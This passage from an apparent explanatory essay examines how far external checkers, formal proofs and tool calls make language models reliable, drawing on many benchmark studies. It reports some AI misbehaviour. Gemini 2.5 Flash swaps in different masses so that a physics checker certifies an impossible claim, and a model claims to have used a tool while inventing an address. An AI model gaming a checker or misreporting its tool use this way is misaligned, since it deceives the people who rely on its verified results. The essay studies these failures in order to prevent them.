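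Shared errors also do less damage here than in voting. Suppose the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Five tries then produce an answer to only about 60% of the questions instead of 98.5%, because retrying doesn't help with problems the model can't solve. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises only to 0.33%, because the checker has five chances to make a mistake on each of those problems.

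This changes the force of Marcus and Davis's argument. In the formula for a single tool call, the model's mistakes set an upper limit on the share of correct answers. With a good checker, they instead limit how many questions the system can answer, and most of the remaining mistakes become refusals. A refusal may be as useless as an error to a student who needs an answer tonight, but it is far safer for a hospital calculating doses, because staff know they have to work out the dose another way.

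The arithmetic holds only if the 0.1% is accurate. A developer may measure that rate on ordinary mistakes, but a model that keeps revising its work until the checker accepts it may end up with the mistakes the checker misses. A test suite has this weakness because it tries only some of the possible inputs. A second checker multiplies the odds again only if it misses different mistakes from the first.

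### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proof comes closest to the ideal. In a proof assistant such as Lean, proofs are written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he wrote, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again.

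According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days in Lean and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof had 129 pages and took months to verify. The Lean proof is too long for anyone to read carefully enough to trust it, but Lean's kernel checks every line.

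Claude did something similar for software in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can find crashes but can't show that none remain. Claude proved that the test programs would finish normally on every input up to a set size, without crashing or misusing memory. In some cases it had to find and fix a bug first, because a proof that faulty code is safe would not have passed.

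Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Earlier work of this kind was slow. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. Reliability does not depend on Claude getting its proofs right the first time, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

Claude's proofs are too narrow to show that the libraries are secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover programs that call a library in a way that none of the tests do, and they don't rule out a library that never crashes but returns the wrong answer.

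The checker may also have a bug. Kleppmann replies that it is a small amount of code that people can verify. A proof can also be run through more than one checker, and if independently written kernels disagree about it, one of them has a bug (Lean, 2026).

### Deciding what to check

Someone still has to tell the checker what counts as correct. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a perfect checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

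Mathematicians face the same difficulty. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026), a survey co-written by Terence Tao, stresses that an accepted proof shows only that a particular formal statement follows from the rules. A translation from ordinary language can pass every automatic check and still change the meaning of the problem. Human experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into formal language before two Google systems together earned 28 of 42 points on them.

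If a model does the translating, the main weakness that Davis and Aaronson found in GPT-4 returns. A checker could have confirmed GPT-4's subtraction of the stone's volume from the water's, but it could have rejected the answer only if someone had already given it a correct description of the cylinder. Even so, reading one statement carefully is much less work than checking a long solution. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line of ordinary notation.

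A badly chosen rule can also reject everything. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, built a program that records office decisions made by models and blocks any that lack the required kinds of supporting document. The program enforced its rule perfectly, but on synthetic cases prepared separately from the rule, it at first blocked every complete file as well as every incomplete one. No number of further tries would have produced an answer.

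For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule that decides whether an answer is right, such as whether an essay is fair or whether someone who asks about "Sky Blue" means the colour or the football club. Developers often use a second language model as the judge instead. This may catch some errors, but the judge also makes mistakes and may share the first model's blind spots, so it lacks the reliability that made outside checking attractive. A program can still check part of such an answer. One rule in Afoud and Wu's pilot, for example, checks whether the answer appears anywhere in the text that the searches returned. As they note, a fixed rule passes any error that it does not describe. This one would pass an answer copied from the wrong paragraph.

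### When the checker relies on the model's figures

A sound checker can still approve a wrong answer if the model supplies the facts being checked. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) showed this with designs in five fields, from drone rotors to drug particles. The model proposed a design, and a physics program calculated whether the design met the goal. If it didn't, the program reported which law the design broke and by how much, and the model could revise the design.

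The most revealing task was about two stars or black holes orbiting each other. The masses m₁ and m₂ determine a quantity called the chirp mass:

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

The prompt fixed the two masses at 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun, and the model's task was to verify that their chirp mass was 50. It is 28.1, so the correct response was to refuse. In one version of the system, the model sent the checker both the masses and its claimed chirp mass. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, sometimes sent a different pair of masses that does have a chirp mass of 50 (two masses of about 57.4 would do, for example). The checker correctly confirmed the calculation and issued a certificate, but for masses other than those in the prompt. This happened in 10 of 15 trials on three such goals.

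The checker in that version was an ordinary tool, since it received only the arguments that the model wrote. Vyas and Stoev then took the fixed masses directly from the goal and had the program calculate the chirp mass, so the model had nothing to alter. With this change, the system issued no false certificates in 80 trials. OpenAI's advice to pass a known order number directly to a refund tool follows the same principle.

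The 80 trials are weaker evidence than they seem, because 50 of them used a wider set of impossible goals on which even the weaker checker had issued only 3 false certificates in 50 trials. The closest comparison comes from the astronomy goals with more random sampling, where false certificates fell from 6 in 15 trials to none in 15. But the case for the remedy rests mainly on its design, because a model that cannot write the masses has no way to substitute others.

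The checks also made the system more useful. Gemini alone produced a valid design for 26 of 50 achievable goals, and with the physics program it produced 44. Of the other six runs, two timed out, three stalled without a verdict, and in one the model wrongly declared the goal impossible. None ended in a false certificate. A certificate still holds only under the program's equations, and a drug mixture that satisfies them may clump in the laboratory because of forces they leave out.

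## Whether models know when they need a tool

A tool cannot correct an answer if the model never calls the tool. How much this lowers overall accuracy depends on the model's accuracy on the questions it answers from memory, which is m in the formula for a single tool call.

Critics expect m to be low because they doubt that a model can recognise the gaps in its own knowledge. Supporters of training expect practice to raise m. Others want the reliable part to be outside the model, so they would let ordinary software decide when to use a tool.

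### Need and utility

Wu and colleagues compared models' decisions about using a tool with the decisions they should have made. They tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on six tasks. In three tasks the tool was web search, and the models had to describe 500 names taken from real chat logs, answer 500 questions from real users, and answer 314 short factual questions. In the other three it was a calculator, and they had to solve 1,319 word problems containing large numbers, calculate 1,000 products of two to seven numbers, and solve the 1,000 squaring problems described earlier. Each model did every task three times, once without the tool, once when required to call it, and once when free to choose.

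The researchers define four quantities for each question:

- True need: the model's score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. For the names, this means that fewer than about 90% of its claims are correct.
- True utility: the score with a compulsory call minus the score without the tool.
- Perceived need: the model's answer when a prompt asks whether it needs help, without describing any tool.
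- Perceived utility: whether the model calls the tool when it is free to choose.

True utility can be negative. The "Sky Blue" search described earlier, which cut GPT-OSS-120B's share of correct claims from 100% to 58%, had a utility of −0.42. Need also limits utility, since a model that already scores 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 from a tool. Need depends only on the model and the question. Utility is harder to predict because it also depends on the tool's output and how the model uses it.

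The table shows the average share of correct claims when two of the models described the 500 names. The percentages in brackets show how often each model searched.

| Model | Never searched | Always searched | Chose for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |

GPT-OSS-120B was better at choosing when to search than the gap between 0.72 and 0.81 suggests. Searching for a random 30% of the names would have raised its score to about 0.66, while its own choices gained nearly three-quarters of the benefit of always searching. But it still often failed to search when searching would have helped. In a repeat of the test with a different search engine, Perplexity, searching improved the answer for 173 names. The model searched for 79 of those (46%) and for 20% of the other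 names.

Asking a model whether it needs help is not a reliable way to find out. Models' answers changed with the wording of the question, and GPT-5.5 sometimes called the search tool after answering that it needed no help.

### How much of the hindsight gap is noise

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85, and the 0.94 in the last column of the table may overstate what it could have scored by choosing better when to use the tool. That column uses the better of two scores for each name, picked after both are known. If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the better of two attempts will beat the average attempt even if the tool makes no difference.

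If every answer contained ten claims, each with an 85% chance of being correct, and searching changed nothing, a single attempt would average 0.85 and the better of two would average 0.91. Chance could therefore in principle account for about 0.06 of GPT-5.5's gap of 0.09, though the real share might be larger or smaller. Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, which adds noise, while names that the model always gets right add none. GPT-5.5 also ran at a setting that makes its answers vary, and using another language model to judge the claims adds some variation too.

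Wu and colleagues describe the hindsight score as an upper bound that no real system could reach, because reaching it would require knowing both outcomes in advance. To remove the noise from this score, they could have run each condition several times, used half the runs to decide whether searching was better for each name, and scored that decision on the other half.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small open models attempt each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator. If a model failed a problem even once, they counted it as needing the calculator for that problem. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model called it.

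| Model | Skipped the calculator when it needed it | Called the calculator when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 31% |

Three of the four models skipped the calculator on most of the problems they could not solve reliably, and lucky attempts cannot explain this result. The standard for reliability is strict, because a model that answers correctly nine times in ten still counts as needing help. But using a calculator has no downside, and even that model would benefit from it.

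Cheng and colleagues add the two kinds of mistake together and report that the models' choices were wrong on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's mistakes were needless calls, which waste a little time, while most of the Llama models' mistakes were failures to call the tool for sums they often got wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, the models' choices were wrong 30.8% to 41.8% of the time.

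### When the difficulty is plain to see

In Wu and colleagues' tests, stronger models were much better at deciding when to use a calculator. The last column again shows how often each model called the calculator.

| Task | Model | No calculator | Always called | Chose for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems with large numbers | GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 (31%) |
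| Products of two to seven numbers | GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 (61%) |
| Squares of numbers with up to 40 digits | GPT-5.5 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.99 (97%) |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.35 (56%) |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B lost almost nothing by choosing for themselves when to use the calculator. They tended to use it more than they needed to. GPT-5.5 called it for two-thirds of the multiplication problems, though it could do 99% of them without it. The word problems were hard for reasons other than arithmetic, so the choice hardly mattered there. Even in hindsight, the best choice would have been to use the calculator for only 4% of them.

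Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025, behaved as the critics would predict. It could not square any of the long numbers unaided, yet it tried 44% of them that way and got every one wrong. In this case, m in the formula's second term is zero.

A 40-digit number looks hard, so a model can learn to call the calculator without knowing anything about its own abilities. The wording of a factual question gives fewer such clues. It doesn't show whether a model's memory of a minor footballer is accurate, and the model may be as confident in a false memory as in a true one. The calculator results are therefore weak evidence about how well the same models judge their own knowledge.

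### Reading the need from inside the model

A model might have usable information about its limits and fail to act on it. To find out, researchers give the model many questions and record its hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. They label each question by whether the model could answer it unaided, then train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden states.

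For most of the open models, Wu and colleagues' classifier predicted true need better than the model's own statements did. When the classifier decided which names GPT-OSS-120B should look up, the model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.76, which matched the score for always searching with 28% fewer searches. But on the real users' questions, the same method lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.57 to 0.50. Searching usually hurt this model's answers there, and the classifier predicts only whether the model needs help, not whether searching will provide it. A second classifier, meant to predict the utility of searching, gave small and uneven gains.

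The comparison also becomes less fair when the number of calls is limited. The classifier ranked all the questions before choosing which should get a call, whereas the model saw them one at a time and the researchers kept only its earliest calls.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar signal in six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their tasks ranged from those most models can do unaided, such as naming the capital of France, to those impossible without a tool, such as dating an invented event. Without instructions about how often to use tools, the models called them far too much. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

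Telling the models that tool calls were expensive cut necessary calls along with needless ones. Averaged over the six models, accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points, and by 11.1 points on the hard tasks. Sun and colleagues then used a classifier to decide when to call a tool, and started each reply with a sentence that either announced a call or ruled one out. This removed 38% of calls, about as many as the warning had, but accuracy fell by only 1.7 points overall and 0.8 points on the hard tasks.

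Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool worked worse than the classifier. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then did not produce a valid call. Supervised training on up to 6,000 examples did not consistently reduce the number of calls. This is weak evidence against training being an easy solution, since the models were small by current standards and the researchers did not report trying reinforcement learning.

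The evidence does not fully support both teams' conclusion that models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it, because a classifier can succeed by picking up features of the question, such as the length of the numbers, that correlate with difficulty for any model. Cheng and colleagues found that their classifier worked clearly better on arithmetic, where difficulty is visible in the expression, than on TruthfulQA, where it mostly is not. Whether the classifier detects the model's knowledge or features of the question may not matter to a developer, since either signal can trigger a tool call. On new arithmetic problems, using the classifier cut Qwen3-8B's wrong choices about when to call a tool from 41.6% to 9.4%. But the method requires access to the hidden states, which companies do not normally give to customers who rent a model.

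### Skipped tools and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) distinguishes between a model failing to call a tool and calling it but disregarding the result, since either can lead to a wrong final answer. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In 750 of them, the model has to look something up, and the simulated tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. For example, if a finance tool returns an unexpected share price and the model answers with the familiar one, it did not use the tool's figure. The other 250 tasks offer the same tools but don't require them.

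Soni tested 19 models once each and labelled every answer by majority vote among a fixed set of rules and two language models. The table shows six of the 19.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 0.00% |
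| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 98.39% |

Grok-4.3 had the best score, though its small lead over the next two models could be due to chance. It skipped the tool nearly seven times as often as it ignored a result. Skipping was the more common failure in all of the 19 models except Llama-3.1-8B. The figures for skipping include invalid calls, so some of these models may have tried to use the tool and failed. This is also how Llama-3.1-8B could call tools on nearly every task that didn't need one and still be counted as skipping them on a fifth of the tasks that did.

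In these tasks the remembered value is always wrong, so a model that skips the tool and answers from memory always fails. In ordinary use some remembered values would be right. But a share price or a drug warning can change at any time, so a model that answers such a question from memory has made a mistake by skipping the tool, even when its answer is right.

Soni attributes the Llama-3.1 models' constant tool calls to how that family was trained, since Qwen2.5-72B is about the same size as Llama-3.1-70B and made no needless calls. Cheng and colleagues' results make this less certain. In their arithmetic test, Llama-3.1-8B called the calculator on only 14% of the problems that did not need it. Llama-3.2-3B called it on 28% of all the problems in that test, but on at least 97% in each of Wu and colleagues' calculator tasks. The prompt, the harness and the kind of task clearly have a large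 influence, so a rate of needless calls depends on the whole set-up and not just the model.

### How often leading models guess

Most of these experiments used models well behind the best available in December 2026. The strongest model in Wu and colleagues' study was GPT-5.5, and neither Cheng and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters. A test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, provides better evidence about current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test to measure both what models know and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. The score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones, and does not penalise declining to answer.

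The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate describes only what a model does when it does not produce the right answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, Artificial Analysis (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

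A model can answer more questions correctly without being better at recognising which ones it can't answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. If the overall score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest guessing rates, at 8%.

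A model with a lower guessing rate can also give users more wrong answers. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses at half of the rest is wrong 10% of the time, while one that knows 30% and guesses at a fifth of the rest is wrong 14% of the time.

Models have improved quickly on the combined measure. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The top score has since risen to 67, which if anything understates the progress, because the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

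These figures do not measure how often the same models would skip a search. A model that guesses when it has only its memory may well use a search engine if it has one, just as GPT-5.5 called the calculator for many products it could have computed alone. But a high rate does mean that getting an answer from the model is poor evidence that the answer is correct. A harness that searched only when the model declined to answer would miss many of its errors.

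### Forcing the call

A developer can avoid the problem by making the tool call compulsory, which sets c to 1 in the formula. On some tasks this is clearly the right choice. It raised Mistral Small 3.1's score on the squares from 0.35 to 0.66. On ToolFailBench, Grok-4.3 used the result correctly in about 98% of the cases where it made a call, so forcing the call could in principle raise its score from 86% to nearly 98%. The gain would be smaller if the tasks where it skipped the call were harder than the others, or if some of the skips were failed attempts to call.

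Forcing models to call a tool does much less as a general policy. Wu and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, for 42 combinations. Compared with letting the model choose, requiring a call raised the score in 9 combinations, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged, to two decimal places, in 25. Many of those ties arose because the model already called the tool on almost every question.

Compulsory tool use could cause large losses. Compulsory search lowered GPT-5.5's score on the short factual questions from 0.66 to 0.57. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the real users' questions from 0.57 to 0.45, below the 0.53 the model scored with no search at all. GPT-OSS-120B described 150 names well from memory, and searching made 48 of those descriptions noticeably worse. A compulsory calculator lowered Mistral Small 3.1's score on the word problems from 0.51 to 0.28. Each call also adds delay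 and usually a fee, and forcing a model to use a tool can produce absurd calls. For example, Meijer's model computed 2 + 3 when asked about a capital city.

Forcing a model to use a tool works best when ordinary code can recognise the questions that need it. A program can send every request for a share price to the price database and every product of long numbers to the calculator, whether or not the model would have used the tool unprompted. People who want the reliable part outside the model favour this approach, and for such questions it is hard to see a good argument against it. It does not help with an open question such as what someone called Damodaran is known for, because no simple rule can determine whether a particular model can answer correctly without the tool.

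### The test that would settle it

The most direct test measures how much better a model would have done with the tool on the questions it chose to answer alone. Wu and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate. If compulsory and voluntary calls work equally well on the questions where the model would have called the tool anyway, the whole difference between its scores with compulsory and voluntary calls comes from the questions it answered alone. Dividing that difference by the share of questions it answered alone gives the average gain it missed on each of them.

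| Model and task | Compulsory call minus free choice | Share answered alone | Average gain missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1, squares | 0.31 | 44% | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, names | 0.04 | 70% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5, names | 0.01 | 68% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5, short factual questions | −0.09 | 51% | −0.18 |

This measure is not based on the better of two outcomes, so noise does not inflate it. On these figures, GPT-5.5's decisions not to search were right on average. But the average can also be near zero if searching would reliably correct some answers that the model reliably gets wrong, and do harm on other questions.

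A decisive experiment would run the strongest current models many times on each question, with and without the tool, and include plenty of questions whose answers models often misremember. The critics would be right about current models if those models kept answering without the tool on questions they nearly always get wrong alone and nearly always get right with it. If such failures became rarer with each new generation, without a matching rise in needless tool calls, the case for training would be much stronger. If a short list of rules in the harness caught most of these failures, developers could fix the problem without waiting for better models.

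## Whether models choose the right tool and write the right call

A model that has decided to use a tool still has to choose which one and write its arguments. These steps are *s* and *a* in the formula for a single tool call. Most of GPT-4's errors on the hardest problems in Davis and Aaronson's tests arose in these steps. Developers can now block many malformed calls automatically, but wrong calls that look valid matter most to the critics' argument.

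### Kinds of faulty call

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues at Salesforce, 2024) tested 13 models on 150 requests about subjects such as films, patents and spaceflight, and sorted the faulty calls into seven kinds. The last column of the table shows whether a harness could block each kind of error by enforcing the tools' schemas and the list of available tools.

| Error | Example | Blocked by a strict schema? |
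|---|---|---|
| Too few calls | The user wants details of the film *Endgame* and where it streams; the model looks up only the details | No |
| Wrong argument value | The user wants jokes about food; the model sends "workplace" | No |
| Wrong argument name | The tool expects "startyear"; the model writes "releasestart" | Yes |
| Wrong argument type | The tool expects the logical value True; the model sends the word "True" | Yes |
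| Repeated call | The model sends a failed call again, unchanged | No |
| Invented tool | The model calls a function that is not on the list | Yes |
| Invalid format | The model writes something the harness cannot read as a call | Yes |

A call can be valid but have a wrong argument value because the model used the wrong unit. If a user asks how long a 50-mile drive takes and the tool expects kilometres, a model that sends 50 will get back the correct time for a 50-kilometre drive.

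*CRITICTOOL* (2025) distinguishes picking a real tool that doesn't suit the task from inventing a tool. ToolScan has no separate category for the first error. Kokane and colleagues saw it, for example when a patent database offered one search by title and another by title and date, but they put it in the category for too few calls.

The best model, an early 2024 version of GPT-4, completed 73% of the requests, and GPT-4o completed 70%. Both failed most often by making too few calls. GPT models tended to answer the first part of a request and stop. Training made a large difference among small models. xLAM-7B, which was trained to call tools, completed 64%, while Llama 3 8B completed 27%.

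All of these models are now old. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of tool-using models and finds substantial progress in choosing a tool for a single request. Performance still dropped when a model had to keep track of earlier turns or decide whether to call a tool at all. Consistent with the table, the review also reports that on Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tasks that needed several functions, models in a dedicated function-calling mode got the number of calls wrong about 77.5 times on average, against 21 times with ordinary prompting. Models can therefore omit calls even when the format guarantees that the calls they make are readable.

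### Guessing what the user left out

Sometimes the model cannot write the right call because the user hasn't supplied the information. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 online services and picked out the problematic ones. Of these, 56.0% lacked a necessary detail, such as the time for an alarm. Another 17.3% contained a mistake, 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do, and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing.

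Wang and colleagues then built a test, NoisyToolBench, by introducing these problems into 200 clear requests. Models often made up the missing value. The researchers attribute this to training models to predict the next token, since a plausible time for the alarm is a more natural continuation than a gap. Strict schemas don't help and may make this worse, because a model that has started a call cannot leave out a required field.

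As a remedy, they tried a prompt that told the model to check before each call whether it had everything it needed, and to ask the user if not. A simulated user supplied the missing detail if the model's question was close enough to the expected one. The table shows results with and without this prompt for requests that lacked a detail.

| Model | Asked the right question | Made the right calls | Gave the right answer |
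|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% → 54% | 26% → 50% | 20% → 50% |
| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% | 16% → 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% | 16% → 34% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, hardly ever asked unless the prompt told them to. One instruction was enough to change that, so they could evidently spot the gap, and the fault lay more in their habits than in their ability. This gives some support to the view that training can fix such errors. But GPT-4o asked the right question 90% of the time and made the right calls only 58% of the time, so it often got the call wrong even after asking.

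The prompt's drawbacks were modest, with GPT-4o asking an average of 0.62 irrelevant or repeated questions per request, and the researchers found no loss of performance on 200 clear requests. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges about 90% of the time, so small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that one model is better.

### Names the model expects

A model can also get a call wrong when it has all the information it needs. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept users' requests the same and changed how the prompt presented the correct tool. In one version they changed only the tool's name. For example, "currency_conversion.get_rate" became "fx_historical_lookup", with the same description and arguments.

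Four recent strong models picked a wrong or non-existent tool for 3.9% to 8.6% of requests when the tools had their original names, and for 19.6% to 31.4% when the tools were renamed. The new names were chosen to share no meaningful words with the originals, so this is a harsher test than most developers would set. However, each tool's function was still clear from its description.

To find the cause, the researchers took the list of tools away from six open models and asked each one ten times which tool it would call for a given request. On average, the tool a model named most often for a request appeared in 61% to 78% of its replies. When the real list contained that tool, errors were rare. When the list contained an equivalent tool under another name, errors were more common the more consistently the model had named its usual tool. The models were partly writing calls from memory instead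 of using the list.

This finding also complicates the case for training. Qi and colleagues tested five published methods for reducing such errors. All five reduced errors with the tool names they had been tuned on but increased them when the names changed, so a benchmark with fixed names would have shown only the improvement. Gorilla, for example, cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrong choices from 22.7% to 13.2% under the original names but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% under the new ones.

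A harness that allows only listed names would stop a model from calling a tool by its old name. The model would then have to choose from the list, which might be enough for it to find the right tool when the alternatives are obviously unsuitable. But if a similar tool is available, the model could pick that one instead, and the call would look valid.

### When no suitable tool exists

Sometimes the right response is to make no call. Yin and colleagues tested this with 296 requests, each of which needed one particular tool. The model had no tools in one condition and a single unsuitable tool in the other, such as one for calibrating a vehicle's sensors when the user wanted to change its route. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies.

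| Model | Failed with no tool | Failed with an unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| ReCall-7B (reinforcement learning with tools) | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (imitation of a reasoning model) | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

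Yin and colleagues trained the first model in the table with ReCall's method, and both rates rose along with its reward on tool tasks. The rates also rose when they trained the same model on school maths without tools, so practice at making calls was not the only cause. They concluded that current ways of improving reasoning inherently make models more likely to invent or misuse tools.

The evidence for such a general claim is uneven. The increase from reinforcement learning is far too large to be chance, and so is Qwen3-8B's increase from 36.2% to 56.8%. But Qwen3-8B's increase with no tool is about 4 replies out of 296, and Qwen3-32B's increase with an unsuitable tool is about 12. The distilled model is a weak comparison because it handles tools badly in general, completing only 11% of ToolScan's requests.

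The test was also strict. In Yin and colleagues' examples for the first condition, the user names the missing tool ("Please use the get_restaurant_address tool"), and the system message doesn't mention that there are no tools. The judge counted any direct answer or attempt to write the missing tool as a failure. Some failures were still serious. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the restaurant tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

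With no tool available, ReCall-7B failed 90.2% of the time. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given lowered that rate only to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of good and bad replies lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues present this as a trade-off between reliability and capability, though they tried only two remedies on one small model.

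*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts this finding and argues that models should learn to decline when they lack what they need. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites evidence that training that combines imitation with reinforcement learning can reduce false statements, while either method alone tends to increase them. That evidence concerns hallucination in general, but it counts against the word "inherently". ReCall also doesn't reward a model for declining a task, and a different reward might well produce different behaviour.

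### The cost of calling a calculator

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Tools All We Need?* that using a tool can itself lower a model's accuracy, an effect they call a "tool-use tax". They took 500 school maths problems from GSM8K and made four more versions of each by adding distracting sentences. One problem asks how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. A distracting sentence might mention that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.

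Three models solved the problems under a series of conditions, each adding one part of tool use. In a separate condition, shown in the last row of the table, the calculator returned the correct answer to the whole problem, whatever expression the model entered.

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning, no tool | 90.72% | 91.40% | 85.44% |
| Prompt in the style of tool use, no tool | 86.76% | 78.56% | 84.84% |
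| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 48.84% | 50.92% | 30.64% |
| Working calculator | 76.60% | 75.76% | 52.08% |
| Calculator that returns the correct final answer | 82.24% | 93.40% | 89.20% |

For GPT-4.1-mini, the first four rows yield three differences:

- Style of the prompt: 86.76 − 90.72 = −3.96
- Making calls: 48.84 − 86.76 = −37.92
- Getting real results: 76.60 − 48.84 = +27.76

They add up to −14.12, so the model did 14 percentage points worse with a working calculator than with no tool. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues interpret this to mean that the calculator's results were useful but did not make up for the harm done by calling it. Most of the benefit was also redundant, since GPT-4.1-mini got 780 problems right with the working calculator and wrong with the useless one, but had solved 744 of those by plain reasoning.

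The last row looks like the strongest evidence that a perfect tool is not enough to make a model reliable. The calculator returned the correct answer, but GPT-4.1-mini still got more than one problem in six wrong and did worse than it had with no tool.

Some of the errors in this condition, however, may come from using the tool's output as an intermediate result. Suppose the model starts Natalia's problem by sending 48 / 2. The result should be 24, the number of clips for May, but the calculator returns 72, the answer to the whole problem. If the model uses 72 as the number for May and adds the 48 clips from April, it will answer 120. The ordinary runs, with a working calculator, give a cleaner measure. In those runs, GPT-4.1-mini made 585 errors on 2,500 problems, and in 93 of them, or 3.7% of all the problems, the calculator's final output was the correct answer. The two Qwen models scored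 higher with the supplied answer than with plain reasoning, so not all the models failed to use it.

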